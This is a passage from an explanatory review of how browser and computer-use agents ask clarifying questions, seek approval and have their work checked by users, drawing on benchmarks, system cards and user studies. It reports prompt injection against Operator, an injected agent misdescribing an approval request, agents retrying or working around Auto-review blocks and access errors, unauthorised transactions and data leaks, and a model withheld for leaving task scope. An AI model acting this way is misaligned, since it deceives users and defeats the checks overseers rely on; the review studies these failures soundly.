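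Even after asking a well-aimed question, the agent often failed to meet the missing requirement. On information tasks, it met the requirement in only 10 of 33 cases, while agents that had the full instruction met the same requirements 61 percent of the time. On action tasks, it met the requirement after asking in 14 of 20 cases.

### Right answers without a question

An agent that never asks can still do well on a test meant to require questions. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents video recorded from a user's point of view, as smart glasses might supply it, along with a shopping, video or map site. In 28 of the tasks, the request could refer to more than one thing in the video. Agents received a prepared reply identifying the one the user meant only if they asked.

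Six models tried these tasks both with the whole video in advance and with the video arriving as they worked. They asked a question in 7 of 336 runs, and 6 of those runs succeeded. Yet the four strongest models succeeded in 50 to 82 percent of runs with the live video.

Chen and colleagues reviewed all 78 successes by those four models. In 69 of them, at least two objects still fitted the request when the agent chose. In three others the agent had received a reply, and in another three it had enough evidence without a reply. The last three were unclear.

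The agents could pass this way because the benchmark scores only the final state of the website, such as whether the right item is in the basket, and not how the agent chose it. Suppose a test used the aquarium task with a family from Oregon. An agent that left the resident box empty without asking where the family lived would pass, and so would one that asked. The test would distinguish the two agents only if the family lived in Washington.

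More generally, if an agent asks in a share *a* of runs, its success rate is

success = a × s + (1 − a) × g

where *s* is how often it succeeds after asking and *g* is how often it guesses right. If *s* is 90 percent and *g* is 80 percent, an agent that always asks scores only 10 points higher than one that never does. A small difference in scores can therefore hide a complete difference in behaviour.

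GPT-6.1 Terra guessed better than chance. It succeeded 20 times with the ambiguity unresolved and failed five times. Choosing randomly between two objects would do at least that well about 0.2% of the time. The model may have picked up hints about which object was more likely, or the task writers may have tended to choose the more obvious one.

Guessing can also be the right decision if the user can easily remove a wrong item from the basket. But if the agent guesses wrong one time in five, the user gets no warning of which guesses are wrong.

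These models asked more often in a separate set of longer tasks that combined ambiguity with later changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash got a reply at 26 of 68 opportunities and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 9 of 68.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) scores the behaviour directly, sorting research agents' responses into three groups: the agent asked, it stated an assumption and went ahead, or it showed no sign of noticing that information was missing. Stating an assumption deserves its own category because a sentence like "I assumed you live outside Washington" takes no time during the task and gives the parent something specific to check afterwards.

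*iPrefBench* (2026), a test for phone agents, separates details the agent could find in the user's history from details only the user knows, so it can count unnecessary questions as well as missing ones.

Training can greatly raise the rate at which agents ask questions, at least for written requests. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked a question in response to 85.6 percent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84 percent of all cases, including those with complete instructions. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in accuracy, so a high rate alone is weak evidence that an agent knows when to ask. The test covers only questions asked before the answer, so it leaves out choices that appear on a website, such as the resident box.

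### Does asking help?

To test this, Li and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra with the same opening requests but required it to ask at least one question before it acted.

| Tasks | Success, free to ask or not | Success, required to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Information, full instruction | 76.2% | 77.6% |
| Information, rewritten request | 58.2% | 54.9% |
| Action, full instruction | 58.3% | 47.2% |
| Action, rewritten request | 27.8% | 28.5% |

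For information tasks, success is the average share of requirements met. Across all the rewritten requests, success fell from 43.4 to 42.1 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent asked 2.4 questions per task and took about nine more steps. On information tasks, its questions didn't draw out more of the missing requirements.

The drop on action tasks with full instructions is based on only 36 tasks. Five went from success to failure, and one went from failure to success. In those five, the simulated user's answer added a condition that wasn't in the instruction, such as a year for which the site had no data, or a wish to confirm by message before hiring someone. The agent followed the new condition and submitted nothing.

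This also happened often in the main experiment, where 78 percent of the simulated user's answers added details that the task didn't contain and 9 percent contradicted the task. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the site's data was for 2024, and all four runs failed.

The experiment shows that forcing Astra to ask this simulated user questions doesn't raise its score. It is much weaker evidence on whether questions help people, because PersonaCUABench always scores the agent against the original instruction. If a parent answers a question by adding that they want to see the total before buying, an agent that stops to show it has served them well, but the benchmark would record a failure. In another run, the user asked for a nearby gym, although the original instruction had named three businesses. The agent found a different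 gym and the user was satisfied, but the run met none of the requirements.

Even perfect questions would not have prevented every error. Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 runs that scored lower with a rewritten request than with the full instruction. Only 17.1 percent lost points solely on requirements the user never mentioned. In 59.9 percent, the agent tried to meet a requirement the user had stated but got it wrong.

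Agents do better when they receive accurate information. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, by rewriting the instructions to state exactly what the scoring program would check. Average success rose from 57.6 to 68.1 percent for GPT-5, from 70.2 to 73.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 50.8 to 55.5 percent for Kimi 2.5.

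The agents could also retry failed tasks up to five times. With specific feedback from a simulated user, GPT-5 reached 73.0 percent and Kimi 72.7 percent, compared with 64.5 and 62.3 percent for retries without that feedback. But the simulated user could see the evaluation results and gave feedback whenever a run failed, so the agents didn't have to detect their own uncertainty. The results are closer to an upper limit on how much good answers could help than to a measure of how well agents ask.

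*AM-Bench* (2026) makes a similarly generous assumption. When an agent asks for clarification, the benchmark's estimate gives that run the result the same agent achieved with the complete request. This is reasonable only if the agent asks about the right thing, gets a full answer and uses it. The result of 10 out of 33 in PersonaCUABench suggests that agents often don't meet these conditions.

### Where Magentic-UI's gain came from

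Mozannar and colleagues report a much larger benefit. They tested Magentic-UI with and without a simulated user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web searches, files and code. GPT-4o ran the agents and played the user, who had a human-written plan for solving each question. The success rate rose from 30.3 percent without the user to 51.9 percent with one.

Only part of this gain of 35 questions can come from the agent asking for help. The simulated user could contribute in several ways:

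- It commented on the plan before work began.
- It answered requests for help, which came in 10 percent of tasks, or about 16.
- It gave the final answer itself when the system produced none, in 18 percent of tasks, or about 29.
- It sometimes revealed the answer by accident. The written plans often contained it, and careful prompting prevented leaks in all but 6 percent of the tasks where the system gave its own answer.

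Even if every request for help had turned a failure into a success, at least 19 of the 35 extra successes would need another explanation. The answers supplied by the user could account for most of them. Mozannar and colleagues don't report how many of those answers were correct, so the contributions can't be separated further. Testing a version in which the user only answered the agent's questions would show how much asking for help contributed.

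In a second test, the simulated user had no written plan but ran on o4-mini, a stronger model than the agents' GPT-4o. Success reached 42.6 percent, a gain of 20 questions, although the agents asked for help in only about seven tasks (4.3 percent). When o4-mini ran the agents without a user, Magentic-UI scored 42.5 percent on a different set of GAIA questions. The gain may therefore come largely from using a better model, whether as the simulated user or to run the agents.

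Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time without waiting for a question. That is fair, but real users rarely have a written solution in front of them, and a parent who already knew how to work out the aquarium saving would have less need of the agent.

### How far simulated users stand in for people

Simulated users are reasonably good for testing whether an agent asks questions and what it asks about, because every model can start from the same request. They provide weaker evidence about whether the answers would help a person.

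The most direct comparison of simulated and real users is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which tested 31 simulated users and 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, pushed back less when things went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. An agent has less to ask about when the user volunteers so much. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated customer gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the task was meant to test.

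Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) that an agent's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real participants in four countries, simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

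Some of these faults are hard to detect. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user altered to give one agent more favourable feedback. The alteration changed the agents' scores and rankings, but three sets of checks for simulated users missed it. PersonaCUABench has no known fault of this kind, but one OpenAI model plays the user, rates the results and marks the information tasks, while another is among the agents tested. Two people rated a sample of the same results on a five-point scale. Their scores matched the simulated user's only about 37 percent of the time and were within one point about 79 percent of the time.

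These tests also leave out that real people may not know the answer. A parent asked whether both adults can prove that they live in Washington might say they need to look for a document. Li and colleagues instructed their simulated user to answer from the task description or, if it didn't cover the question, to say whatever the person plausibly would. That may be why it invented so many details.

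People may also answer late. In PersonaCUABench and EgoUseBench, the reply arrives before the agent's next step, but a parent might reply an hour later, after the site has logged the agent out or the cheapest tickets have gone.

People also change their minds, sometimes because of the agent's question. A parent who learns from it that one membership includes a free guest may decide they want that one. EgoUseBench includes changed requests, but they arrive on a fixed schedule and don't depend on what the agent has found.

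These differences skew the results in different directions. Instant, well-informed answers, like those in the GAIA test, probably make asking look more useful than it is. Invented answers make it look less useful when they are scored against an instruction that doesn't include them.

### Questions in real use

The largest body of evidence from real users again comes from Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, it stops to ask questions more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to CFA UK's repost of a summary of Anthropic's February 2026 study. Cosmic, a software company, puts the rates at 16.4 percent of turns for questions and 7.1 percent for interruptions.

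Not all of these stops are clarifying questions. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 turns, covering tasks of all levels of complexity:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
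| To get approval before acting | 11% |

A missing password or a CAPTCHA stops an agent in an obvious way. The choices between approaches and the vague requests, together 48 percent, are closer to what a browser agent would need to notice on the aquarium's site.

Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it starts, may also affect how often it stops. If Claude stops to ask twice as often as users interrupt it, that could mean Claude recognises problems early or that users have stopped watching.

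In Microsoft's 2025 study of Magentic-UI, five of the 12 participants wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague, and one suggested that the agent begin a restaurant search by asking about budget and whether the user is vegan. Two preferred to get several questions in one interruption. The participants had used the system for only an hour, though, and might feel differently after answering its questions every day for a month.

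## Which actions should wait for the user's approval?

An approval request comes after the agent has decided what to do, unlike a clarifying question. An agent that asks "Shall I pay for this membership?" has already picked the membership.

Approval can't correct every wrong assumption. If the aquarium family only wants to know how much a pass would save, the agent never does anything that needs permission, so an unticked resident box affects the total without the parent being asked about it. If the agent goes on to buy the pass, the parent gets a chance to stop it, but may still approve the wrong one if the request doesn't name the pass level.

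### Magentic-UI's action guard

In Magentic-UI, every action passes through a check called the action guard before an agent carries it out. Mozannar and colleagues built it in two stages. First, the guard looks up a label that a developer has given to each type of action:

- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file. The system asks the user to approve it.
- Never irreversible, such as scrolling. The agent goes ahead.
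- Maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button. The guard passes the action to the second stage, where a language model judges whether the user needs to approve it.

The labels save time because a language model doesn't have to check actions like scrolling. But most actions that matter on a website are clicks. The agent clicks to open the aquarium's calendar, tick the resident box and pay for the tickets, so all three actions get the same label and the judge has to make nearly all the important decisions.

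Some actions that look harmless also can't be undone. Scrolling through an inbox sends screenshots of it to the company that hosts the model, and the user can't take those back. A separate control helps a little by letting users list the websites the agent may open without asking.

### Confirmations, takeover and watch mode

OpenAI trained the model behind Operator to ask for approval itself. For OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. This led to four kinds of safeguard:

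- Confirmation. The agent asks before it finalises an action with outside effects, such as completing a purchase or sending an email.
- Takeover. The user operates the browser to enter passwords and payment details.
- Watch mode. On sensitive sites such as email, the agent pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page.
- Refusal. The agent declines some tasks entirely, such as bank transfers or buying stocks.

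Watch mode takes much more of the user's attention than a confirmation. If an agent spends ten minutes sorting email, the user has to stay for all ten, whereas reading a confirmation might take fifteen seconds. Watch mode also checks only that the user is present, and someone can keep the page open and move the mouse now and then without following what the agent does.

OpenAI ran the model without these safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected uses, such as shopping and managing email. It made 13 mistakes, eight of which users could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five were severe or hard to reverse: an email to the wrong person, two cases of labels wrongly removed from many emails at once, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and the wrong item in a food order.

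OpenAI then tested the safeguarded model on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The model asked for confirmation in an average of 92 percent of the cases that needed it. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent.

The 92 percent is a recall rate, so it doesn't account for unnecessary requests. An agent that asked before every click would score 100 percent but be tiresome to use.

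### How many mistakes get through?

A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the agent asks and the user then notices the problem. A rough estimate, which is not OpenAI's own, combines the two:

remaining mistakes = m × (1 − r × d)

Here m is the number of severe mistakes the agent would make if it never asked for approval, r is the share of those mistakes it asks the user to approve, and d is the share of those requests in which the user spots the mistake. If m is 5 per 100 tasks and r is 92 percent, 0.4 severe mistakes remain per 100 tasks when the user spots every one they are asked about, and 2.7 remain when the user spots half.

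| Share of mistakes the user spots | Remaining if the agent asks 92% of the time | Remaining if the agent asks 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.4 | less than 0.1 |
| Three-quarters | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Half | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| A quarter | 3.9 | 3.8 |

If a user spots half the mistakes, making the agent ask more reliably prevents only about 0.2 more mistakes per 100 tasks, while helping the user spot three-quarters of them prevents more than one more per 100.

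By the same formula, OpenAI's 90 percent figure seems optimistic. With r at 92 percent, users would have to spot about 98 percent of the mistakes they are asked to approve to cut the total by 90 percent. OpenAI may have weighted mistakes by severity or used some other method, but the figure seems unlikely to hold for users who only glance at the request.

The estimate also assumes that an agent asks for approval as reliably when it has made a mistake as when it hasn't, which seems doubtful for some mistakes. If an agent mistakes a "Place order" button for a link to the order summary, it has no reason to ask. With only 100 prompts, the true rate of severe mistakes could plausibly have been from about 2 to 11 per 100.

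### Newer measurements

OpenAI has repeated the confirmation test on later models. It reran the test in May 2025, when it moved Operator to a model based on o3 (OpenAI, 2025). The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) followed in July, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has figures for four models.

| Model | All risky actions | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, GPT-4o version | 92% | – | – |
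| Operator, o3 version | 94% | 100% | – |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

OpenAI says ChatGPT agent's score of 91.0 percent is an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were scoring errors. When OpenAI scored the two versions of Operator again for the same comparison, they got 90.8 and 92.1 percent, slightly lower than before. Differences of one or two points between models therefore mean very little.

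The overall rate barely changed between January 2025 and April 2026, while the rate for payments stayed close to 100 percent. One possible reason is that the broader set includes debatable cases, such as small calendar changes, where the model's judgment about whether approval is needed differs from the test's answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a more informative test, because it counts bad outcomes instead of requests. OpenAI put its models in workplace applications such as email, sales and project management, and gave them deliberately difficult tasks with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files. Each task could be completed safely. The models did the tasks once without the confirmation policy and once with it. The policy, which users get by default, consists of written instructions about when to stop and get approval.

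| Model | Any bad outcome, without policy | Any bad outcome, with policy | Unauthorised transactions, without policy | Unauthorised transactions, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The written policy greatly helped the older models, cutting Sol's bad outcomes by more than half. Astra improved much less, probably because OpenAI had already trained it to be careful with consequential actions. For purchases, though, the policy mattered more than the choice of model. Terra with the policy made fewer unauthorised transactions than Astra without it, and when both had the policy, they made almost the same number.

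These rates show that a model can have the rule about asking and still break it. They don't describe ordinary use, because the tasks were designed to cause trouble, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that in September 2026 OpenAI held back another Astra model that had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. A confirmation rule that the agent applies to itself depends on the agent staying within its instructions.

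### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The main browser products now differ in which actions need the user's approval. The table is based on the late November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and the August versions of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

| | ChatGPT cloud browser | Claude in Chrome | Gemini auto browse |
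|---|---|---|---|
| Before work begins | Asks before using each new website | Usually starts without asking in the default mode | Shows a plan for the user to approve |
| Ordinary clicks | No separate approval | An automatic safety check by default, or approval of each action in Manual mode | No separate approval |
| Submitting a form | Asks if the result is a commitment or hard to reverse | Asks if the form needs sensitive information | Asks |
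| Paying or creating an account | Asks, then does it | Not allowed | Asks the user to take over |
| Passwords | The user types them into a form the model can't see | Asks before entering sensitive information | Google's password manager signs in, with permission |

The default shown for Claude applies to its newer side panel, Cowork. In the older panel, the user first approves a plan in Manual mode, and Claude then works within it without asking about every click.

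If the aquarium family decided to buy a membership, ChatGPT would ask before opening the aquarium's site and again before paying. Gemini would show its plan, probably ask before submitting the form with the family's details, and then hand the checkout page to the parent. Claude could compare the prices, but the parent would have to buy the membership. In their default modes, none of the three would normally stop for approval at the resident box.

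The parent probably spends a little more time on Gemini's takeover than on ChatGPT's request, but the takeover shows them the dates, the membership level and the total. With ChatGPT, how much they see depends on what the agent includes in its message and whether they open the page.

Users can loosen most of these settings. ChatGPT users can let the agent visit any website, which OpenAI advises against, but the agent still asks before consequential actions. In Claude's Skip mode, Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing checks its actions. Anthropic also states that Claude needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information in every mode, and it's not obvious how both statements can be true.

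Claude's default mode, Auto, checks each action for dangers such as leaked data or hidden instructions in a page. It blocks actions it judges unsafe, then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking about every step. A parent would catch Claude choosing Tuesday when the family wanted Saturday, but Auto's checks would let that through because there is no safety reason to block it.

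In July 2026, OpenAI told users of its cloud browser to keep to public websites that didn't require payment or a login. By November, the agent could sign in, stay signed in for later tasks, and keep working after the user had closed their computer. Watch mode in 2025 stopped the agent when the user left, whereas the cloud browser relies on the agent to stop when it needs the user.

Google warns that Gemini may complete a purchase without permission, and it calls user monitoring the most important protection. It also holds the user responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases.

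### When approval becomes a habit

Most approval requests are for actions that are fine. Suppose an agent makes 5 severe mistakes in 100 tasks and asks for approval twice per task. Even if it asks before every severe mistake, only one request in 40 involves one. If it asks before every action and a task takes seven actions, the figure is one in 140. After approving 139 requests in a row, a user may not read the next one closely.

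As agents improve and make fewer mistakes, users have even less reason to expect one, so they may miss a larger share of those that remain.

Direct evidence that users approve requests out of habit is limited. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, but careful users would do the same if nearly all of the actions were fine. A better test would insert a few actions that users clearly ought to refuse and count how many they approve. Some people do seem to find the requests a nuisance. *ChatGPT Confirm Reviewer*, an extension on the Chrome Web Store, can press ChatGPT's confirm button automatically in chats where the user has turned this on, so the request still appears but the user no longer has to review it.

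The rule for clarifying questions needs one more term to cover approval. A request is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the user notices, L is the cost of the mistake, and c is the cost of reading the request. Suppose a purchase has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a wrong purchase takes an hour to sort out, and the user notices half of such errors. The request saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.5 minutes on average, which is worth half a minute of reading. If the agent is only setting a search filter that takes a minute to correct, the saving is about 1.5 seconds.

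Asking about the filter may also make the purchase request less useful. If a stream of trivial requests reduced the user's chance of noticing a wrong purchase from a half to a sixth, the benefit of asking about the purchase would only equal the burden of the interruption. So there is a good case for requiring approval only for payments, messages, deletions, legal terms, access rights and the sharing of personal information, and letting the agent search, sort and fill a basket freely. Experienced users of coding agents also reduce interruptions when they switch on automatic approval, though that setting can remove important requests too.

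Whether an action should wait for the user's approval depends on the site. Submitting a form might run a search on one site and book a non-refundable ticket on another.

### What the user can answer

Magentic-UI's action guard gives the user two choices, approve or disapprove. If the agent is about to buy the dual membership and the parent wants the family level, disapproving stops the payment but doesn't indicate what was wrong. The agent might try the same purchase again or switch to day tickets.

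In Claude's Manual mode, the Cowork panel lets the user deny an action, allow it once, or allow everything on that website. For the parent with the wrong membership, allowing everything is the worst choice, but it's also the one that stops the requests. The older panel has a more useful third option at the planning stage, where the user can click "Make changes" and describe what they want. ChatGPT asks in the chat, so the parent can reply "the family one, please".

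Users can also write their own rule into the request. In one of OpenAI's example prompts for ChatGPT in Chrome, which Rijo lists, the user asks it to fill in a registration form and "stop before submitting". This works well for users who know in advance which step worries them. Developers can set such rules for a whole product, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to follow a developer's confirmation policy alongside OpenAI's own rules for high-risk actions.

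A refusal is useful only if the agent respects it. OpenAI tested this with Auto-review, a second model that can block a coding agent's commands. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5 percent of runs, mostly by trying much the same command again, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning from the software, such as an access error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. Agents may respect a person's refusal more than an error message, but these tests didn't measure that.

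### Malicious pages

Approval also gives some protection against prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains instructions that the agent mistakes for the user's. In January 2025, 23 percent of 31 such attempts succeeded against Operator, compared with 62 percent before OpenAI added protections to the model. Agents are now harder to fool, but attackers can try repeatedly. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5 percent of scenarios with Astra and 27.0 percent with Sol.

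If an injected instruction tells the agent to buy something or email a file, a confirmation prompt lets the user refuse. OpenAI describes confirmations, watch mode and refusals as "speed bumps" for attackers, which seems about right.

An approval request can mislead the user if the agent writing it has been deceived. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a planted email told Operator to fill in a survey. Operator stopped and asked for approval, but it told the user that they had sent the email and requested the survey. OpenAI counts this as a success. A user who remembered sending no such email would refuse, but a hurried one might well believe Operator's account.

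Some attacks may also succeed without any action that looks important. For example, an agent can leak private information by typing it into an ordinary-looking form. In OpenAI's workplace tests, the confirmation policy reduced Sol's rate of data leaks from 14.1 to 8.8 percent but left Astra's about the same, at 4.3 percent without the policy and 4.5 percent with it.

Checks outside the agent help because they can still work when a page has fooled the agent. Chrome compares addresses with a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before Gemini opens one, according to 9to5Google. A page's content can't change the list, but the list protects only the sites on it. For logins, ChatGPT uses a second model to look for signs of phishing, and shows the user the website's address and a preview of the form.

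Users may also get into the habit of dismissing automatic warnings. Operator had a separate monitor that paused the agent when the screen seemed to contain an injected instruction. It caught 99 percent of 77 test attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. At 30 screens per task, that is about one false warning every ten tasks. Most users would probably see many false warnings before a real attack.

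## Do people catch wrong answers, and what helps them?

Checking a finished answer, like reviewing an approval request, helps only if the user notices that something is wrong. In controlled tests published in 2026, people accepted about a third to three-fifths of wrong results. New ways of displaying an agent's work made checking faster, but there is little evidence so far that they made it more accurate.

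### Pizza, recipes and the aquarium

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents. In the first study, participants who were new to Magentic-UI gave it three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. The researchers then checked the results that each participant and the agent had produced together.

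| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out the saving from an annual aquarium pass | 12 | 10 |

Mozannar and colleagues appear to describe the same sessions in the Magentic-UI paper. The tasks match, and several participants' comments appear word for word in both, so the two papers count as one study of 12 people.

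In the failed pizza order, a participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, but the basket held only two. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent hadn't scrolled down to an appetizer section whose heading was already on the screen. Only one of the other five lists was fully correct, though the researchers accepted some that were incomplete but reasonable. One participant noticed a missing recipe and decided that five out of six was good enough.

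The most common error in the aquarium task was an estimated youth price, which the agent used six times when it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

The score of ten wrong out of 12 is also lenient, because the researchers treated the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else. For example, pricing the tickets for a family from outside Washington didn't count as an error. Only two participants noticed that assumption, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the system didn't fulfil their requests.

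People checked the agent's work in very different ways. One read the code and every screenshot, while another glanced at results as they appeared. Several looked mainly at the final answer, and others investigated only if the answer looked wrong. People who checked only suspicious answers wouldn't catch a plausible youth price that the agent had estimated. One participant saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site and said this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

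Accepting an agent's output when it is wrong is called overreliance, and it isn't always careless. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people accepted AI output when checking seemed to take more effort than it was worth, and relied on it less when explanations made checking manageable. Designs that made people think before accepting an answer also reduced overreliance, but users preferred the easier systems, even though they did worse with them.

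Checking Magentic-UI's work took a lot of effort. Nine of the 12 participants complained that its reasoning, screenshots or plans were too long, too repetitive or hard to match to distinct steps.

### Three shorter summaries

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study tried three shorter ways of presenting a finished run:

- A flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes in order, such as finding the ticket price, finding the pass price and subtracting.
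- Citations are underlined phrases in a short written account of the answer. Each phrase opens the screenshots that support it.
- A specification lists the requirements that the answer must meet, and then the assumptions the agent made, such as that the family doesn't want to bring guests.

The researchers wrote all the summaries by hand from real GPT-4o runs, and people could still open the full trace. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether each answer was correct. They could also say they had too little information, which counted as right for some tasks. Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

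| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but tasks took about two minutes longer with it. Each display was tested on different tasks, so the specification may have done best because the errors in its tasks were easier to find.

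The reasons people gave are more informative than the scores. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one added that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But a reasonable process can easily produce a wrong answer. For example, the right way to do the aquarium task is to open the site, find two prices and subtract one from the other, but a flowchart of those steps looks the same whether or not the agent ticked the resident box.

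Evidence could mislead people in a similar way. Some accepted a wrong answer because they could see support for every criterion they had thought of. Others didn't open all the screenshots.

But people also caught errors by examining the process. One noticed that the agent had never read a review to check whether the reviewer had a child, as the task required. People went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some found the specification's list hard to connect to what the agent had done. People seem to need the process for context, even though it is poor evidence that the agent carried out each step properly.

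One advantage of the specification was that it could show what the agent had failed to find. A participant who valued this felt that the other two displays made the results look more reliable than they were.

### Quicker checks and misplaced confidence

In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement showed the relevant text and a highlighted screenshot.

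Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from runs with GPT-5, half of them wrong. Each used the new display for four answers and a copy of Magentic-UI's original display for the other four. The researchers balanced which tasks went with which display, so this comparison is much fairer than the second study's.

| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
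| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the results:

g = J × (M_new − M_original) / s

Here each M is an average, s is the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), and J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. Finding an error took 41 seconds less with the new display, and the times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Dividing gives −0.67, and the correction brings it to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. (The calculation for overall accuracy is slightly different, because the same people used both displays.)

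These labels describe only the size of an effect in the sample. The interval shows how certain the effect is by giving the range of true effects that would fit the data reasonably well. For time, the range runs from a large speed-up to a slight slowdown. For confidence, it only just excludes zero, and since the researchers calculated several effects, one of the intervals could have excluded zero by chance.

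Correct judgements rose from 35 to 37 out of 48 with the new display because participants rejected fewer right answers, not because they caught more wrong ones. The paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that they rejected two right answers with the original display and none with the new one.

Twelve people are enough to show how checking goes wrong, but too few to rule out a useful improvement. Even if all 24 judgements per display were independent, the results would be consistent with a true change of nearly 30 percentage points in either direction.

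With the original display, people's average confidence rating was 5.1 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one, so lower confidence was some indication that an answer was wrong. With the new display, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. If that pattern is real, users lost a warning sign that might have prompted them to check again.

The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so the display showed a tick even when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easiest to verify, such as arithmetic, although the subtraction in the aquarium task is the part most likely to be right. They tended to miss errors elsewhere.

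Participants could use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have made the results for the two displays more similar. Several wanted an easier way to check answers because they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### HANSEL

If people are going to reopen the websites, a display could take them straight to the right pages. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built a system that does this. They first examined 96 recorded runs by browser agents, which averaged 12.3 steps on 5.2 pages. A person checking the answer needed, on average, only 3.1 of those steps and 2.2 of those pages. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

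HANSEL picks out the useful pages after the agent has finished:

1. It converts the agent's log into a standard list of steps. Step *i* is s_i = (o_i, r_i, a_i, u_i), where o_i is what the agent observed, r_i its reasoning, a_i its action and u_i the page's address.
2. It groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page.
3. It gives a language model, GPT-5.4, the user's request, the final answer and the grouped steps. The model chooses the pages that led to the answer and marks the text or settings that matter on each.
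4. It opens each chosen page live, repeats the agent's searches, filters and scrolling, and highlights the marked items in red.

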